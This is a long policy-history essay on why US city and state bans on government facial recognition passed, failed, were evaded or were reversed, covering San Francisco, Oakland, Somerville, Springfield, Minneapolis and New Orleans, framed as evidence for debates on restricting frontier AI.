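# Why local bans on government facial recognition passed, failed or were reversed, and what that implies for restricting frontier AI

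## What did the bans forbid, and who could pass them?

Facial recognition is software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces. American police departments have used it since at least 2001, and for most of that time no law dealt with it. Spivack and Garvie reported in *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States* that by 2016 a quarter of the country's nearly 18,000 police agencies had access to a system. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first city to ban its own departments from using the software. About two dozen cities, counties and states later restricted government use. Other campaigns for such laws failed. Some of the laws that passed expired, councils rolled back others, and some had little effect because police found ways around them.

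These bans were early cases of American governments forbidding a use of artificial intelligence outright. They therefore offer useful but imperfect evidence to people who now want to restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them.

### How a search works

A facial recognition search starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. *Facial Recognition Report* (Geraghty, 2021), a guide for the National League of Cities, divides the process into four steps. The software detects a face in the picture, then normalises it, correcting the image so that it can be compared with others. Next, it measures the features and turns them into a numerical code, or template. Finally, it compares that template with those of known faces in a database. Each comparison produces a score for how similar the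 two templates are, and the software lists the people with the highest scores as candidates. An officer then has to choose among them. MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post that the list may include dozens of people. If the person in the picture is not in the database, every name on the list is wrong.

Many of the databases hold only mugshots, but Geraghty counted at least 26 states that let police search driver's licence photographs, and Spivack and Garvie counted 31. Clearview AI sells police access to billions of images it copied from social media and other websites.

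Live facial recognition applies the same comparison to a running video feed, checking each passing face against a watchlist and sending an alert when one matches. It scans everyone who walks past the camera, whereas a search after a crime checks one suspect's picture. Some police forces have been willing to give up live use to keep searches. ABC7 News' *Oakland bans city use of facial recognition tech* reports that Oakland police asked the council to forbid only real-time applications and let officers go on using a neighbouring county's mugshot system, but the council forbade both.

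### Four kinds of law

In 2020, Spivack and Garvie sorted existing bills and laws into bans, moratoria and regulatory bills. Their scheme still works if we add a fourth category, the surveillance oversight ordinance, which covers police technology in general.

A ban forbids government bodies to obtain or use facial recognition and has no end date. San Francisco's ordinance (City and County of San Francisco, 2019) makes it "unlawful for any Department to obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or information it produces. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that without the restriction on information, a city employee could ask someone else to run the search. The ordinance covered software that verifies a face as well as software that identifies one. This included the face lock on mobile phones, and within months the city had to amend the law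 so that its staff could use their work phones. Nearly all the bans did not restrict private companies, but Portland, Oregon, also barred businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, such as restaurants.

A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or lasts until the legislature authorises use. Spivack and Garvie call these the time-bound and directive forms. A 2020 Maryland bill was time-bound, with a sunset clause that would end the act after one year "with no further action required by the General Assembly". A 2019 Massachusetts bill took the directive form, forbidding government use "absent express statutory authorization" and listing what any authorisation had to contain. If legislators do nothing, a directive moratorium stays in force, but a time-bound one expires and, as Spivack and Garvie warned, police can use the technology again with no safeguards. The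 form therefore determines whether supporters or opponents of police use need to win a new vote.

Springfield, Massachusetts, changed its proposed moratorium from time-bound to directive during debate. Spivack and Garvie record the moratorium as running until 2025, but that end date comes from the original proposal. The version that passed 11–2 lasts until the council approves a police policy on facial recognition, according to WAMC, the local public radio station.

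Rules permitting use let the police keep the technology under conditions. Washington State's law of March 2020 requires "meaningful human review" when officials rely on facial recognition in legal decisions, a warrant for ongoing or near-real-time surveillance, and disclosure to criminal defendants. Spivack and Garvie thought narrow rules were more likely to pass than bans because police and vendors would support them, but reported that some advocates worried a weak law would use up the political capital needed for a strong one. Rules and moratoria can overlap. Spivack and Garvie classified a 2019 California statute as regulation, though it stopped police from "installing, activating, or using any biometric surveillance system" with body cameras. It was a moratorium on that one use because it banned it completely until 1 January 2023.

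A surveillance oversight ordinance, often called CCOPS after the campaign "Community Control Over Police Surveillance", requires public notice and a council vote before an agency acquires surveillance technology. It doesn't itself forbid any particular device, so a council that likes facial recognition can approve it. San Francisco's ban is part of such an ordinance. Before buying, borrowing or seeking money for surveillance equipment, a department there "must obtain Board of Supervisors approval by ordinance" (the Board is the city's council) for a written policy on how it will use the equipment. The department must also publish an impact report at least 30 days before the first public meeting on the proposal, and later report on its use of the technology. New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills, Cities and States Take up* (2020) counted fourteen cities with oversight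 laws by September 2020.

### Who decides

In many American cities, an elected council passes ordinances and a mayor can veto them. The threat of a veto is often enough to weaken an ordinance. Springfield's mayor, Domenic Sarno, threatened a veto for months but never had to use it, because the councillors negotiated a weaker text with his chief of staff.

Police chiefs and police commissions sometimes hold the power instead. In Milwaukee, a Wisconsin law gives the police chief authority over department policy, and the city council can change or reject a policy only with ten of its fifteen votes, according to FOX6's *MPD details facial recognition technology plans; concerns persist*. After a long and hostile hearing before the city's Fire and Police Commission in February 2026, the chief decided to stop using facial recognition. Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology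 leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026) reports that he announced this less than 24 hours after a meeting at which the commission took no formal action. Milwaukee's ban is therefore a department directive without a council vote behind it, and a chief can withdraw it.

State legislatures can bind every police force in the state, subject to the governor's veto. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) describes how Massachusetts Governor Charlie Baker pushed for exceptions to a statewide restriction before he agreed to sign it in late 2020. A state can also take away its cities' power to legislate on a subject (preemption), because cities get their powers from the state.

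A city council can bind the city police because they are a city department, subject to its ordinances and budget, but it generally can't bind other law enforcement agencies. The county sheriff is usually an elected officer of a separate government. State police answer to the governor and the legislature, and a council cannot give orders to the FBI because the Constitution places federal law above local law. San Francisco is both a city and a county, but its ordinance still exempts the sheriff and the district attorney in their investigations if they certify in writing that they need a technology. It also excludes federally regulated facilities at the airport and port.

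Police forces share information constantly, so a force covered by a ban may still get search results from an agency that is not. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, runs a facial recognition search whenever it gets an identification request, and its director told The Markup that San Francisco's ban does not apply to it. A borrowed search is one that another agency or a private body runs for a police force that is not allowed to run its own, or does not.

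A council cannot stop another agency from using facial recognition, but it can bar its own officers from requesting searches or using the results. Minneapolis police had used the county sheriff's system 237 times in five years, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. The city's 2021 ordinance barred them from using that system or requesting searches from partner agencies. The sheriff kept the system. Pittsburgh's 2020 ordinance, by contrast, "shall not affect activities related to databases, programs, and technology" that another government entity runs. Council member Ricky Burgess told his colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition," and voted for the ordinance under protest.

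Only Congress could bind federal agencies. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, first introduced in 2020, would do so. It would also pressure states and cities to adopt similar limits by making some federal grants conditional on them.

### From May 2019 to December 2026

- 2019: San Francisco voted on 14 May, as Fortune (2019) reported. Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley, Brookline, Northampton and Alameda followed by the end of the year.
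- January to May 2020: Cambridge passed a ban, Springfield its moratorium and Washington State its rules.
- June to December 2020: Boston and Austin acted in June, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. Easthampton, Jackson, both Portlands (Maine and Oregon), Pittsburgh, Madison and New Orleans came after them.
- February 2021: Minneapolis passed its ban.
- July 2022: New Orleans reopened facial recognition to its police for violent crimes, by a 4–2 vote that Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022) records.
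- January 2023: California's body-camera moratorium reached its end date.
- March 2024: San Francisco's voters loosened the oversight half of the city's ordinance, so that police may use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it. The ban on facial recognition stayed.
- May 2024: MacMillan revealed borrowed searches by police in Austin and San Francisco.
- February 2026: Milwaukee's police chief issued his directive. The county sheriff, deciding separately, also declined to use the technology, as FOX6's *Milwaukee County Sheriff's Office won't use facial recognition tech* reports.
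- March 2026: Fresno, California, moved in the opposite direction, with a council resolution backing facial recognition at its own City Hall.
- August 2026: Urbana, Illinois, adopted an oversight ordinance, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*.
- September 2026: Milwaukee's directive was still in place, and members of Congress reintroduced the federal moratorium bill on the 25th, as Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, notes.

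Cities adopted most of the bans within about two years. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in the next two years. Seven of the ten bans that Spivack and Garvie list date from 2019, which leaves about eleven of the 18 for 2020.

| Year | New local bans |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 |
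| 2020 | about 11 |
| 2021 | 5 |
| 2022 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 |

These figures are approximate because organisations count different things. EFF lists 17 communities, including Springfield, whose law is a moratorium, and New Orleans, whose council has since loosened its ban. It leaves out Alameda, Easthampton, Austin and Jackson. The Markup had found 17 bans to examine by January 2021. In 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group whose members sell such equipment, counted only prohibitions on police use and found them in 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont. The Milwaukee police chief's directive and Urbana's oversight ordinance, both from 2026, would not add to the table because neither is a ban.

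### Six outcomes

A campaign counts as passed if its ban or moratorium became law and covered all or nearly all of the government's use, as Cambridge's did by a 9–0 vote. It counts as passed with carve-outs if the law exempts a named agency or purpose it would otherwise cover. Madison's council voted 17–2 for a ban, but *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (The Daily Cardinal, 2020) reports that police may still use the technology to investigate human trafficking. A campaign counts as failed if its proposal never became law, as happened to most state bills. The Security Industry Association found that proposals to ban or heavily restrict the technology had stalled or lost in at least 17 states in 2020 and 2021, according to the security-trade magazine SDM (2021).

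The remaining outcomes apply to laws already in force. A law counts as lapsed if it reached its end date without renewal, like California's rule on body cameras. It counts as repealed if lawmakers removed it or again allowed a use it had forbidden, as New Orleans did in 2022. Lapse and repeal are both rollbacks. A law counts as evaded if it remained in force but police still obtained facial recognition results. By MacMillan's count, Austin's police received the results of at least 13 face searches from a neighbouring department after the city's 2020 ban.

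A single city can fit several of these labels. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020 and partly repealed it nineteen months later. In April 2026, Stanley (2026) of the American Civil Liberties Union reported in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that police were still using live facial recognition in violation of what remained of the ban.

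## Who campaigned for the first bans, and how did they win?

Most of the people who campaigned for the first bans came from local privacy groups and state affiliates of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They had already persuaded several councils around San Francisco Bay and Boston to adopt surveillance oversight ordinances, so by 2019 they had allies, friendly council members and wording that needed only a few more sentences to ban facial recognition.

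### San Francisco adds a ban to an oversight law

Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traced the city's law to a traffic stop that involved a different technology. On 30 March 2009 a police camera that reads number plates wrongly flagged the Lexus of Denise Green, a 47-year-old Black woman, as stolen. Between four and six officers pointed guns at her, according to the ACLU's *San Francisco Woman Pulled Out of Car at Gunpoint* (2014), and they made her kneel and handcuffed her. The stolen vehicle was a grey GMC truck with a different plate, as EFF noted. Green sued and lost at first, but in the Ninth Circuit's *Green v. City & Ctny. of San Francisco* (2014) a federal appeals court held that a jury could reasonably find for her. The city ended up paying her $495,000, by MIT Technology Review's figure. (Mehrotra dates the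 stop itself to 2014, the year of the appeal ruling.)

Campaigners were still using the case in 2019 as a local example of officers acting on a computer's mistake, but it doesn't explain the timing. Oakland Privacy's *San Francisco Approves Oversight of Surveillance Tech* (2019) dates the campaign to April 2017, when the citizens' group opened talks with the office of Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, about an oversight law. In November 2018 voters approved Proposition B, a privacy policy that Peskin had proposed. Peskin's fact sheet, *"Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance" & Facial Recognition Ban*, presents the ordinance as a way to carry out that vote.

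The ban appears to have been added later. During the talks, Amazon was marketing its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to police departments, and Oakland Privacy cites this as one reason the city went further than earlier oversight laws. The ban took up only five sentences of the final twelve-page law, according to The Daily Beast's *Facial Recognition Bans*.

On 9 April 2019 a coalition of 25 organisations wrote to the mayor and supervisors. Their letter, the ACLU of Northern California's *Support for the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance* (2019), argued that the software made more errors with darker-skinned people and that police mugshot databases reflected past over-policing. It said the city should refuse the technology even if it became accurate, because the government could use it to follow people to a clinic, a protest or a religious service. The coalition also objected to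 the exemption for the sheriff and the district attorney.

Residents who opposed the ordinance worried mainly about equipment other than facial recognition. *Video Surveillance Legislation Needs Re-Thinking* (2019), a letter requesting amendments, defended neighbourhood security cameras, whose footage officers used as evidence against burglars. Frank Noto, president of the community group Stop Crime SF, however, objected to the facial recognition ban. He told the ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous* that his group favoured a moratorium because a permanent ban would rule out future uses such as identifying a kidnap victim.

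The Board's Rules Committee amended the draft on 6 May. The resulting text, in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), exempted federally regulated facilities at the airport and port from the ban but not from the oversight rules. It also excused a department that received a facial recognition result by accident, provided that staff had not asked for it and that they logged it in an annual report. The exemption for the sheriff and district attorney remained, but with the minimum conditions the coalition had said it would accept: their certifications became public records, and a copy had to go to the Board's clerk so that supervisors could hold a hearing.

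An earlier version would have made it a misdemeanour to knowingly misuse the city's surveillance equipment. The enacted law instead gave residents a private right of action, meaning they could sue over violations. After giving the city 30 days to correct a violation, a resident could ask a court to make it comply, and could recover legal fees if they won.

San Francisco supervisors made some amendments at the police department's suggestion, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. In MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in*, a police spokesman said the department was happy to see some of its concerns addressed but could not yet judge the full impact.

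The full Board took up the ordinance on 14 May. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2019), Peskin moved a last set of amendments and all nine supervisors present agreed to them. Departments got 180 days instead of 120 to propose policies for equipment they already had, and could keep using it while the Board considered those policies. The ordinance then passed 8–1, with two co-sponsors absent. A week later the Board gave it final approval by 10–1.

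Catherine Stefani cast the only vote against the ordinance. *Surveillance Legislation* (2019), a memo from the local technology industry group sf.citi to its members, summarises the supervisors' questions. Stefani asked how many officers would have to leave the streets to write policies, and a police commander estimated two to four employees over the next year or so. She also asked whether rejecting the transit agency's policies would endanger passengers, and the agency's representative said it would. None of the questions in the memo is about facial recognition. The memo may have left some questions out, but the official list of floor amendments shows a similar focus, since every change except a corrected cross-reference concerned oversight. Supervisors argued about the paperwork for existing cameras and plate readers, not about the ban that passed with it.

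The ordinance needed correcting almost immediately. In June the San Francisco Board of Supervisors passed a second ordinance to change which office could give departments more time to propose policies for their existing equipment, and Mayor London Breed let it take effect without her signature. In December the board voted 11–0 to allow devices with facial recognition if the manufacturer installed the feature, the department needs the device for something else, and staff do not use the feature. This let staff keep their work phones. Departments with such devices must certify every year that they comply.

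The December amendment also weakened the law in two ways. It limited lawsuits to people affected by a violation that the city had failed to correct within 30 days. It also confined the ban to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", whereas the original covered any facial recognition technology. Read literally, the new phrase might exclude another agency's system, although the Board kept the condition that staff may not request results.

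### Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley

San Francisco voted first. The next three cities, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, were already considering bans by the day of that vote, according to the ACLU of Northern California.

Ben Ewen-Campen, a city councillor in the Boston suburb of Somerville, proposed the city's ban in spring 2019 as an addition to a draft oversight policy, according to SouthGATV's *Beyond San Francisco, more cities are saying no to facial recognition*. Common Dreams' *Privacy Advocates Celebrate as Massachusetts City Becomes Second in US to Ban* (2019) reports that the ACLU's Massachusetts affiliate worked on the ordinance with him. He had nearly won before the debate began, because nine of the eleven councillors sponsored the measure, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), and the mayor supported it. It passed 11–0 on 27 June.

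Ewen-Campen explained facial recognition with a comparison that required no knowledge of software. In a statement from the ACLU of Massachusetts, he said it amounted to making everyone wear an identification badge in public, which few residents would support as a law. The comparison went into the City of Somerville's *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville* (2019), which opens by comparing face surveillance to requiring people to carry and display photo identification at all times.

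EFF praised Somerville for acting before the harm occurred, which it thought was far easier than undoing the harm later. Ewen-Campen's position was less absolute than his ordinance. He conceded to Biometric Update that facial recognition could be useful in terrorism cases and other serious emergencies, and that much of the public might eventually accept it. In *Facial recognition technology banned by city* (Grimes, 2019), he described the ban as lasting until society could agree on transparent, democratic rules. But the ordinance had no end date, so anyone who wanted such rules would have to persuade the council to change the law.

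Oakland already had a standing Privacy Advisory Commission, which Oakland Privacy says it helped to create. The city set it up after residents protested against secret plans for a federally funded centre that would combine surveillance feeds from across the city. The commission's chairman, Brian Hofer, was both a city appointee and a campaigner. He had helped to draft oversight ordinances for six Bay Area governments, according to Golden Gate Xpress. He also had a personal reason to distrust surveillance equipment, because sheriff's deputies had held him at gunpoint after a plate reader wrongly identified his rental car as stolen.

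Rebecca Kaplan, the president of Oakland's council, sponsored the ban. She argued that the city had worked for years to reduce racial disparities in policing and that misidentification could get people killed. The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, replied in a report to the council that the department had no plans to buy live facial recognition and that the existing oversight law was enough. As a fallback, she supported the narrower ban on live use, but the council rejected it.

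The Daily Beast reported that fewer than ten people spoke on the measure when it came up on 16 July, and nobody spoke against it. All eight council members voted for the ban, which needed a second vote in September to become final.

Berkeley's council unanimously adopted its oversight ordinance in 2018. San Francisco modelled its own law on that ordinance, according to the City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019). In that proposal, council member Kate Harrison asked her colleagues to amend Berkeley's ordinance to include the ban San Francisco had added in its version. Berkeley's ban became law before the end of 2019.

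### How the text spread

Hofer told The Daily Beast that he had copied San Francisco's ban and pasted it into Oakland's existing ordinance. He had written the San Francisco text with Peskin and Matt Cagle, a lawyer with the ACLU of Northern California. By then 13 cities had oversight laws that the ACLU had helped to write, and the same amendment would fit into each one.

This saved a council member from having to define the technology, decide which departments to cover or find a lawyer to write an enforcement clause. Colleagues could also see that another city's council had passed such a law. San Francisco took two years to get from Oakland Privacy's first meeting to the vote, whereas Oakland's council acted two months after San Francisco's. Soon afterwards, council members in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ithaca, New York, called Kaplan to ask for copies. Cagle said that legislators interested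 in a ban were contacting the ACLU every few days.

The Daily Beast reported that Oakland's text in July matched San Francisco's word for word. If so, Oakland also copied the broad wording that San Francisco had to correct in December.

A willing sponsor mattered as much as the model text. In every city whose campaign left a detailed record, one elected council member took charge of the ban: Peskin in San Francisco, Ewen-Campen in Somerville, Kaplan in Oakland, Harrison in Berkeley, Marc McGovern in Cambridge and Orlando Ramos in Springfield. The model text had no effect until one of them introduced it, and each was also a colleague of the people whose votes the campaign needed.

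Massachusetts had the densest group of bans. Brookline and Northampton followed Somerville, and then came Cambridge, where McGovern had proposed the measure in late July 2019. He thanked the state's ACLU affiliate for its help, according to The Harvard Crimson. Springfield passed its moratorium in early 2020, and Boston passed a ban that June. Easthampton and Worcester later brought the total to eight, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts, which counts Springfield's moratorium as a ban.

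The ACLU of Massachusetts used these local wins to argue for a statewide moratorium. WBUR's *Somerville bans government use of facial recognition tech* (2019) reports that Kade Crockford, the affiliate's technology director, called on the legislature to pass one when Somerville voted. The affiliate made the same demand when Cambridge passed its ban. The same organisation was making the same arguments in city after city, which probably explains the clustering better than neighbouring councils independently reaching the same view.

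Campaigners chose cities partly because city councils can act quickly. Somerville's council passed its ban in a few months, while the state legislature was still debating the issue. Cagle thought councils were more responsive because they answer to fewer people than state legislatures do. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a national digital-rights group, pointed out that councils and mayors also control police spending.

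### What each ally supplied

Two more organisations had signed the San Francisco letter by the time of the vote, bringing the total to 27. The 27 signatories included civil liberties groups, Democratic clubs, socialists, advocates for homeless people and a libertarian organisation, but no company, police association or trade union. Some of them did more of the campaign work than others.

The ACLU affiliates did most of the legal work. Cagle helped draft San Francisco's law, and his colleagues in Massachusetts worked with Ewen-Campen. By July 2019 the ACLU was advising lawmakers in five states and preparing a step-by-step guide for people petitioning their own councils. In 2018 the Northern California affiliate had also tested Rekognition by comparing photographs of members of Congress with mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. People of colour made up 39 per cent of the false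 matches but only about a fifth of Congress. ABC7 News reports that Kaplan's paper to Oakland's council cited the test.

EFF met with San Francisco's lawmakers while the ordinance was in committee and ran a web page where supporters could contact the Board. Oakland Privacy had written usage policies and impact reports for several kinds of surveillance equipment, so it could show officials how an oversight law would work day to day.

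Fight for the Future joined the San Francisco coalition only after the April letter. Its main contribution was to argue against compromise. Libertarians and industry figures who wanted safeguards were offering a regulatory framework, and campaigners needed a reason to turn it down. Greer called such a framework "a trap" because it skipped the debate over whether the technology should exist.

Racial justice groups linked facial recognition to what residents already knew about the police. Color of Change's *Tell the SF Board of Supervisors* gave supporters a sample letter that mentioned Amazon's software alongside the story of a Black woman held at gunpoint (Green). Immigrant groups, including Centro Legal de la Raza and the Asian Law Caucus, had a more specific fear about federal immigration officers. The coalition's letter warned that these officers had bought access to a database of vehicle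 locations that local police departments could contribute to, and that they might obtain other local surveillance data too. This was a strong argument in cities that had promised not to help with deportations. At Oakland's meeting, a young speaker asked the council to pass the ban and keep the city a sanctuary.

Some residents thought the council had the wrong priorities. An elderly Black woman told Oakland's council that police profiled her son and grandson every time they went outside. She asked how members could discuss facial recognition when they had never dealt with racism.

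Faith in Action Bay Area, the Coalition on Homelessness and several LGBTQ groups signed the letter, but there is little evidence of what else they did. Their names probably helped by showing supervisors that the demand came from well beyond privacy specialists. Local political clubs could also mobilise voters. A call script, ISF's *Support the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance*, apparently from the activist group Indivisible SF, told residents they did not need to call the five supervisors who already supported the measure. A majority on the eleven-member Board was six, so callers had to win over only one more supervisor.

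Technologists influenced the campaign mainly through research. The coalition's letter cited a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial face-analysis products made more errors with women and darker-skinned people. Those products guessed a person's sex from a photograph rather than searching a database for a match, so the study was indirect evidence about police searches. Peskin's fact sheet also mentioned objections from technology workers, shareholders and the industry itself.

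The Tenth Amendment Center, a libertarian group that encourages states and cities to resist federal power, signed the same letter as San Francisco's Democratic Socialists. It also published approving accounts of the new laws, including San Francisco's. Its support let campaigners present the cause as more than a left-wing one, but there is no sign that it changed any votes on San Francisco's liberal board. Not all libertarians agreed with the Center. Matthew Feeney of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, preferred rules that would forbid live facial recognition and limit searches to people wanted for violent crimes.

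### Were these simply cheap wins in liberal cities?

The coalition may deserve little of the credit for the bans if liberal councils were only forbidding something that their police did not do. The Daily Beast observed that the first three cities were "deeply politically blue" and that nobody knew whether a conservative city would follow. San Francisco's police were not using facial recognition when the ban passed, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*, though they had run a trial between 2013 and 2017. Oakland's police had no software of their own.

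Liberal politics alone can't explain the bans, because the same councils treated other surveillance equipment differently. San Francisco let its police keep the plate readers that had led officers to force Green to her knees, subject to a policy and a vote. It banned only facial recognition, which the department said it was not using. Campaigners had a principled reason to treat the two differently, since people can leave a car at home but not a face. Still, the Board banned an unused tool outright and gave departments extra time for tools in daily use. Catherine Crump, a law professor at Berkeley, told the ABA Journal that she had never before seen communities halt the use of a surveillance technology.

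New York is also a Democratic city, but it did not pass a ban. Its police had used facial recognition since 2011, and in 2018 searches led to 998 arrests, by the police commissioner's count. He opposed any ban.

| City | Police use in 2019 | Position of police leaders | Result by summer 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | None, by the department's account; earlier trial | Sought amendments | Ban |
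| Oakland | No software of its own | Wanted to ban live use only | Ban |
| Springfield | None, and no plans | Defended the technology | Moratorium |
| New York | Routine since 2011 | Opposed any ban | No ban |

New York differs from the others in size and in the political influence of its police, so one comparison isn't conclusive. But it suggests that existing use of facial recognition was a bigger obstacle to bans than local politics.

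Low use was not enough to produce a ban, though. By Spivack and Garvie's figures, most police agencies had no access to a system in 2016, yet hardly any of the places they served passed a ban. The ones that did had an organised campaign and a sponsor on the council. With little to give up, thousands of places could have passed a ban, and the campaigners' work explains much of why these few did.

Springfield is the best test of whether such a campaign could overcome resistance. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some cities and states ban facial recognition technology* describes it as a former manufacturing city of 155,000, with a mostly Latino or Black population and no reputation for liberal activism. Lawsuits over police brutality and misconduct had cost the city millions of dollars. The police said they had no plans to use facial recognition, but Ramos wanted to block it because he expected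 it to increase racial profiling.

At a hearing in October 2019, the police commissioner, Cheryl Clapprood, asked the council to trust her to pursue the technology carefully. Councillor Tracye Whitfield replied that, as a dark-skinned Black woman, she could not approve something that would target her more than it would target Clapprood, who is white. The mayor was threatening a veto, and Ramos planned to reintroduce his proposal in January.

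The council eventually settled for the moratorium it had negotiated with the mayor's office, while Somerville's council, with its mayor's support, passed a full ban within months. So the campaign could win outside the usual liberal strongholds and against the city's own police leadership, but it had to accept a weaker law.

Springfield counts against only half of the rival explanation, because its police were not using the technology either. Cagle believed in 2019 that right-leaning places could pass bans too, citing Nashville, Tallahassee and Yellow Springs, Ohio, which already had oversight laws. None of the three had passed a ban by the end of 2020. A harder test came in February 2021, when Minneapolis barred its police from using facial recognition after they had relied on the county sheriff's system for years.

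## What did protests and the exposure of secret police use change?

San Francisco, Oakland and Springfield restricted a technology that their police did not own and mostly did not use. In Minneapolis, New Orleans, Norfolk and Milwaukee, police had already used facial recognition before lawmakers considered restricting it, often through systems that belonged to others. New York's police were in a similar position and kept the technology. In the other four cities, the campaigns for restrictions won, each after events that made it harder for officials to side with the police.

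### Minneapolis after the murder of George Floyd

A Minneapolis coalition called Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology and Military Equipment (POSTME) first proposed a broad oversight ordinance. After a city police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, the coalition set that proposal aside and concentrated on banning facial recognition, according to the technology magazine Motherboard. Many residents feared that police were using the software to identify protesters.

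Munira Mohamed of the state's ACLU affiliate worked on the campaign. She told Motherboard that ordinary middle-aged white residents would have been harder to persuade without the killing, though nobody could know how the original ordinance would have fared. By her account, the protests mattered mainly because they made more people receptive to the case campaigners were already making.

Residents also had reason to doubt what the police told them about facial recognition. In 2018 a police spokesperson said the department had no plans to use it, according to the Star Tribune's *Minneapolis passes restrictive ban on facial recognition use by police, others* (2021). In fact the department was by far the biggest client of the county sheriff's system. Techdirt's *Minneapolis, Minnesota Becomes The Latest Major City To Pass A Facial Recognition* (2021) reports that the number of requests the sheriff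 processed for outside agencies, including the department, rose from 18 in 2015 to 308 in 2019 and 516 in the first nine months of 2020.

Minneapolis council member Steve Fletcher gave notice of a proposed facial recognition ban in October 2020. The council passed it 13–0 on 12 February 2021, and the mayor let it take effect without signing it (Minneapolis City Council, *Ordinance No. 2021-006*, 2021). The city had received 31 letters about the proposal, all in favour. Smart Cities Dive reports that council members approved it without discussion in a batch of 14 items.

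The police did little to oppose the proposal in public. The department and the state police association declined to comment for Axios' *Minneapolis bans police from using facial recognition tech* (2021). After the vote, Chief Medaria Arradondo complained that the council had acted without "any consideration or conversation, insight or feedback" from him. Mohamed replied that the ACLU had raised the subject at its quarterly meetings with him.

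At the same meeting, the council approved $6.4 million to hire and train police recruits, because an unusually large number of officers had quit after Floyd's death. So the members were not simply voting against the police. Banning facial recognition took no officers off the streets and cost almost nothing, which probably made it one of the easier ways to respond to the previous summer's demands.

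The ordinance was written more carefully than the chief's complaint might suggest. From the start it allowed staff to unlock phones with their faces, which San Francisco had forgotten to do. A department that wants a further exception must explain why it needs one and how it will monitor the use, and the council must hold a public hearing before deciding. If staff obtain information by violating the ban, the city must delete it where the law permits and may not accept it as evidence in its own proceedings. Residents can ask a court to make the city comply, after giving it 30 days to correct the violation, but the city accepts no liability for damages.

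The campaign didn't get the oversight system it first wanted. After the vote, the coalition was still working on a broader measure that would cover drones and thermal cameras, according to the Minnesota Daily. Journalist Tony Webster, who had sued the sheriff's office to reveal its use of facial recognition in 2016, told the paper he feared a "wink wink" relationship in which the sheriff's staff passed on information informally.

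### New Orleans discovers what its police were doing

In New Orleans, work on the ban helped expose the police's use of facial recognition. Council member Jason Williams and the citizens' group Eye on Surveillance had drafted an ordinance to ban several surveillance technologies and regulate the rest. At a hearing in the summer of 2020, the administrator of the city's video surveillance centre told the council that "the city doesn't have any of that technology available for our use". Council member Helena Moreno said everyone seemed to agree on not using it. Like San Francisco's supervisors before them, members thought they were banning something nobody used.

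That autumn Williams's chief of staff, Keith Lampkin, spoke with the police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, to make sure the draft would not cause the police unnecessary trouble. Ferguson told him that officers were using facial recognition. The department then confirmed this to The Lens, a local news site, which reported it in *New Orleans Police Department using facial recognition despite years of denial* (2020). Officers obtained searches through "state and federal partners", and the department had no written policy on these searches and no figures for how often officers obtained them.

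New Orleans had avoided admitting that its police used facial recognition. When the ACLU of Louisiana requested records that November, the city answered that the police did "not employ facial recognition software". A police spokesman later explained that "employ" had meant "own". A month earlier, records had shown that Los Angeles police used the technology about 30,000 times in a decade, although they had denied using it as late as 2019, according to Techdirt's *New Orleans PD Finally Admits It Uses Facial Recognition Tech After Denying*.

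The discovery at first delayed the ordinance, because the council postponed a vote it had expected to hold in early November. In the meantime, the ACLU of Louisiana (2020) obtained nearly 50 pages of emails, which the city released in the week of the rescheduled vote. In them, New Orleans police asked the state police to run searches, starting in 2018. The Lens' *City releases dozens of pages of emails on police use of facial* reports that the emails showed a formal arrangement between the two forces.

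The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* describes the December meeting. Ferguson called facial recognition "a tool in the toolbox" and said eyewitnesses make the same kinds of mistakes. He also said he hadn't known his department had access to it. He and some council members asked for another delay so the police could write a policy. Williams and Moreno answered that the city should forbid the technology until a policy was in place. Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance told the council that the real subject was "how the NOPD has been lying to us for years". The council passed the ordinance 6–1.

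The final version was much weaker than Williams's first draft. During the year the council had removed a ban on licence plate readers and the requirements for approval, oversight and regular reports, which would have covered the city's entire surveillance system. The final version banned facial recognition and three other technologies: software that tracks people by features such as clothing, predictive policing, and devices that imitate mobile phone masts to intercept calls. The city said it didn't use the phone devices and had stopped using its main tracking software in 2019.

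The scandal helped to pass the facial recognition ban, but it did not bring back the reporting rules that could have revealed the searches earlier. The ordinance also let the city use evidence from facial recognition if no city official had requested it or known about it. An Eye on Surveillance organiser told Motherboard that the measure had to be "dragged across the finish line", and the group already expected attempts to reverse it. The council partly reversed it in 2022.

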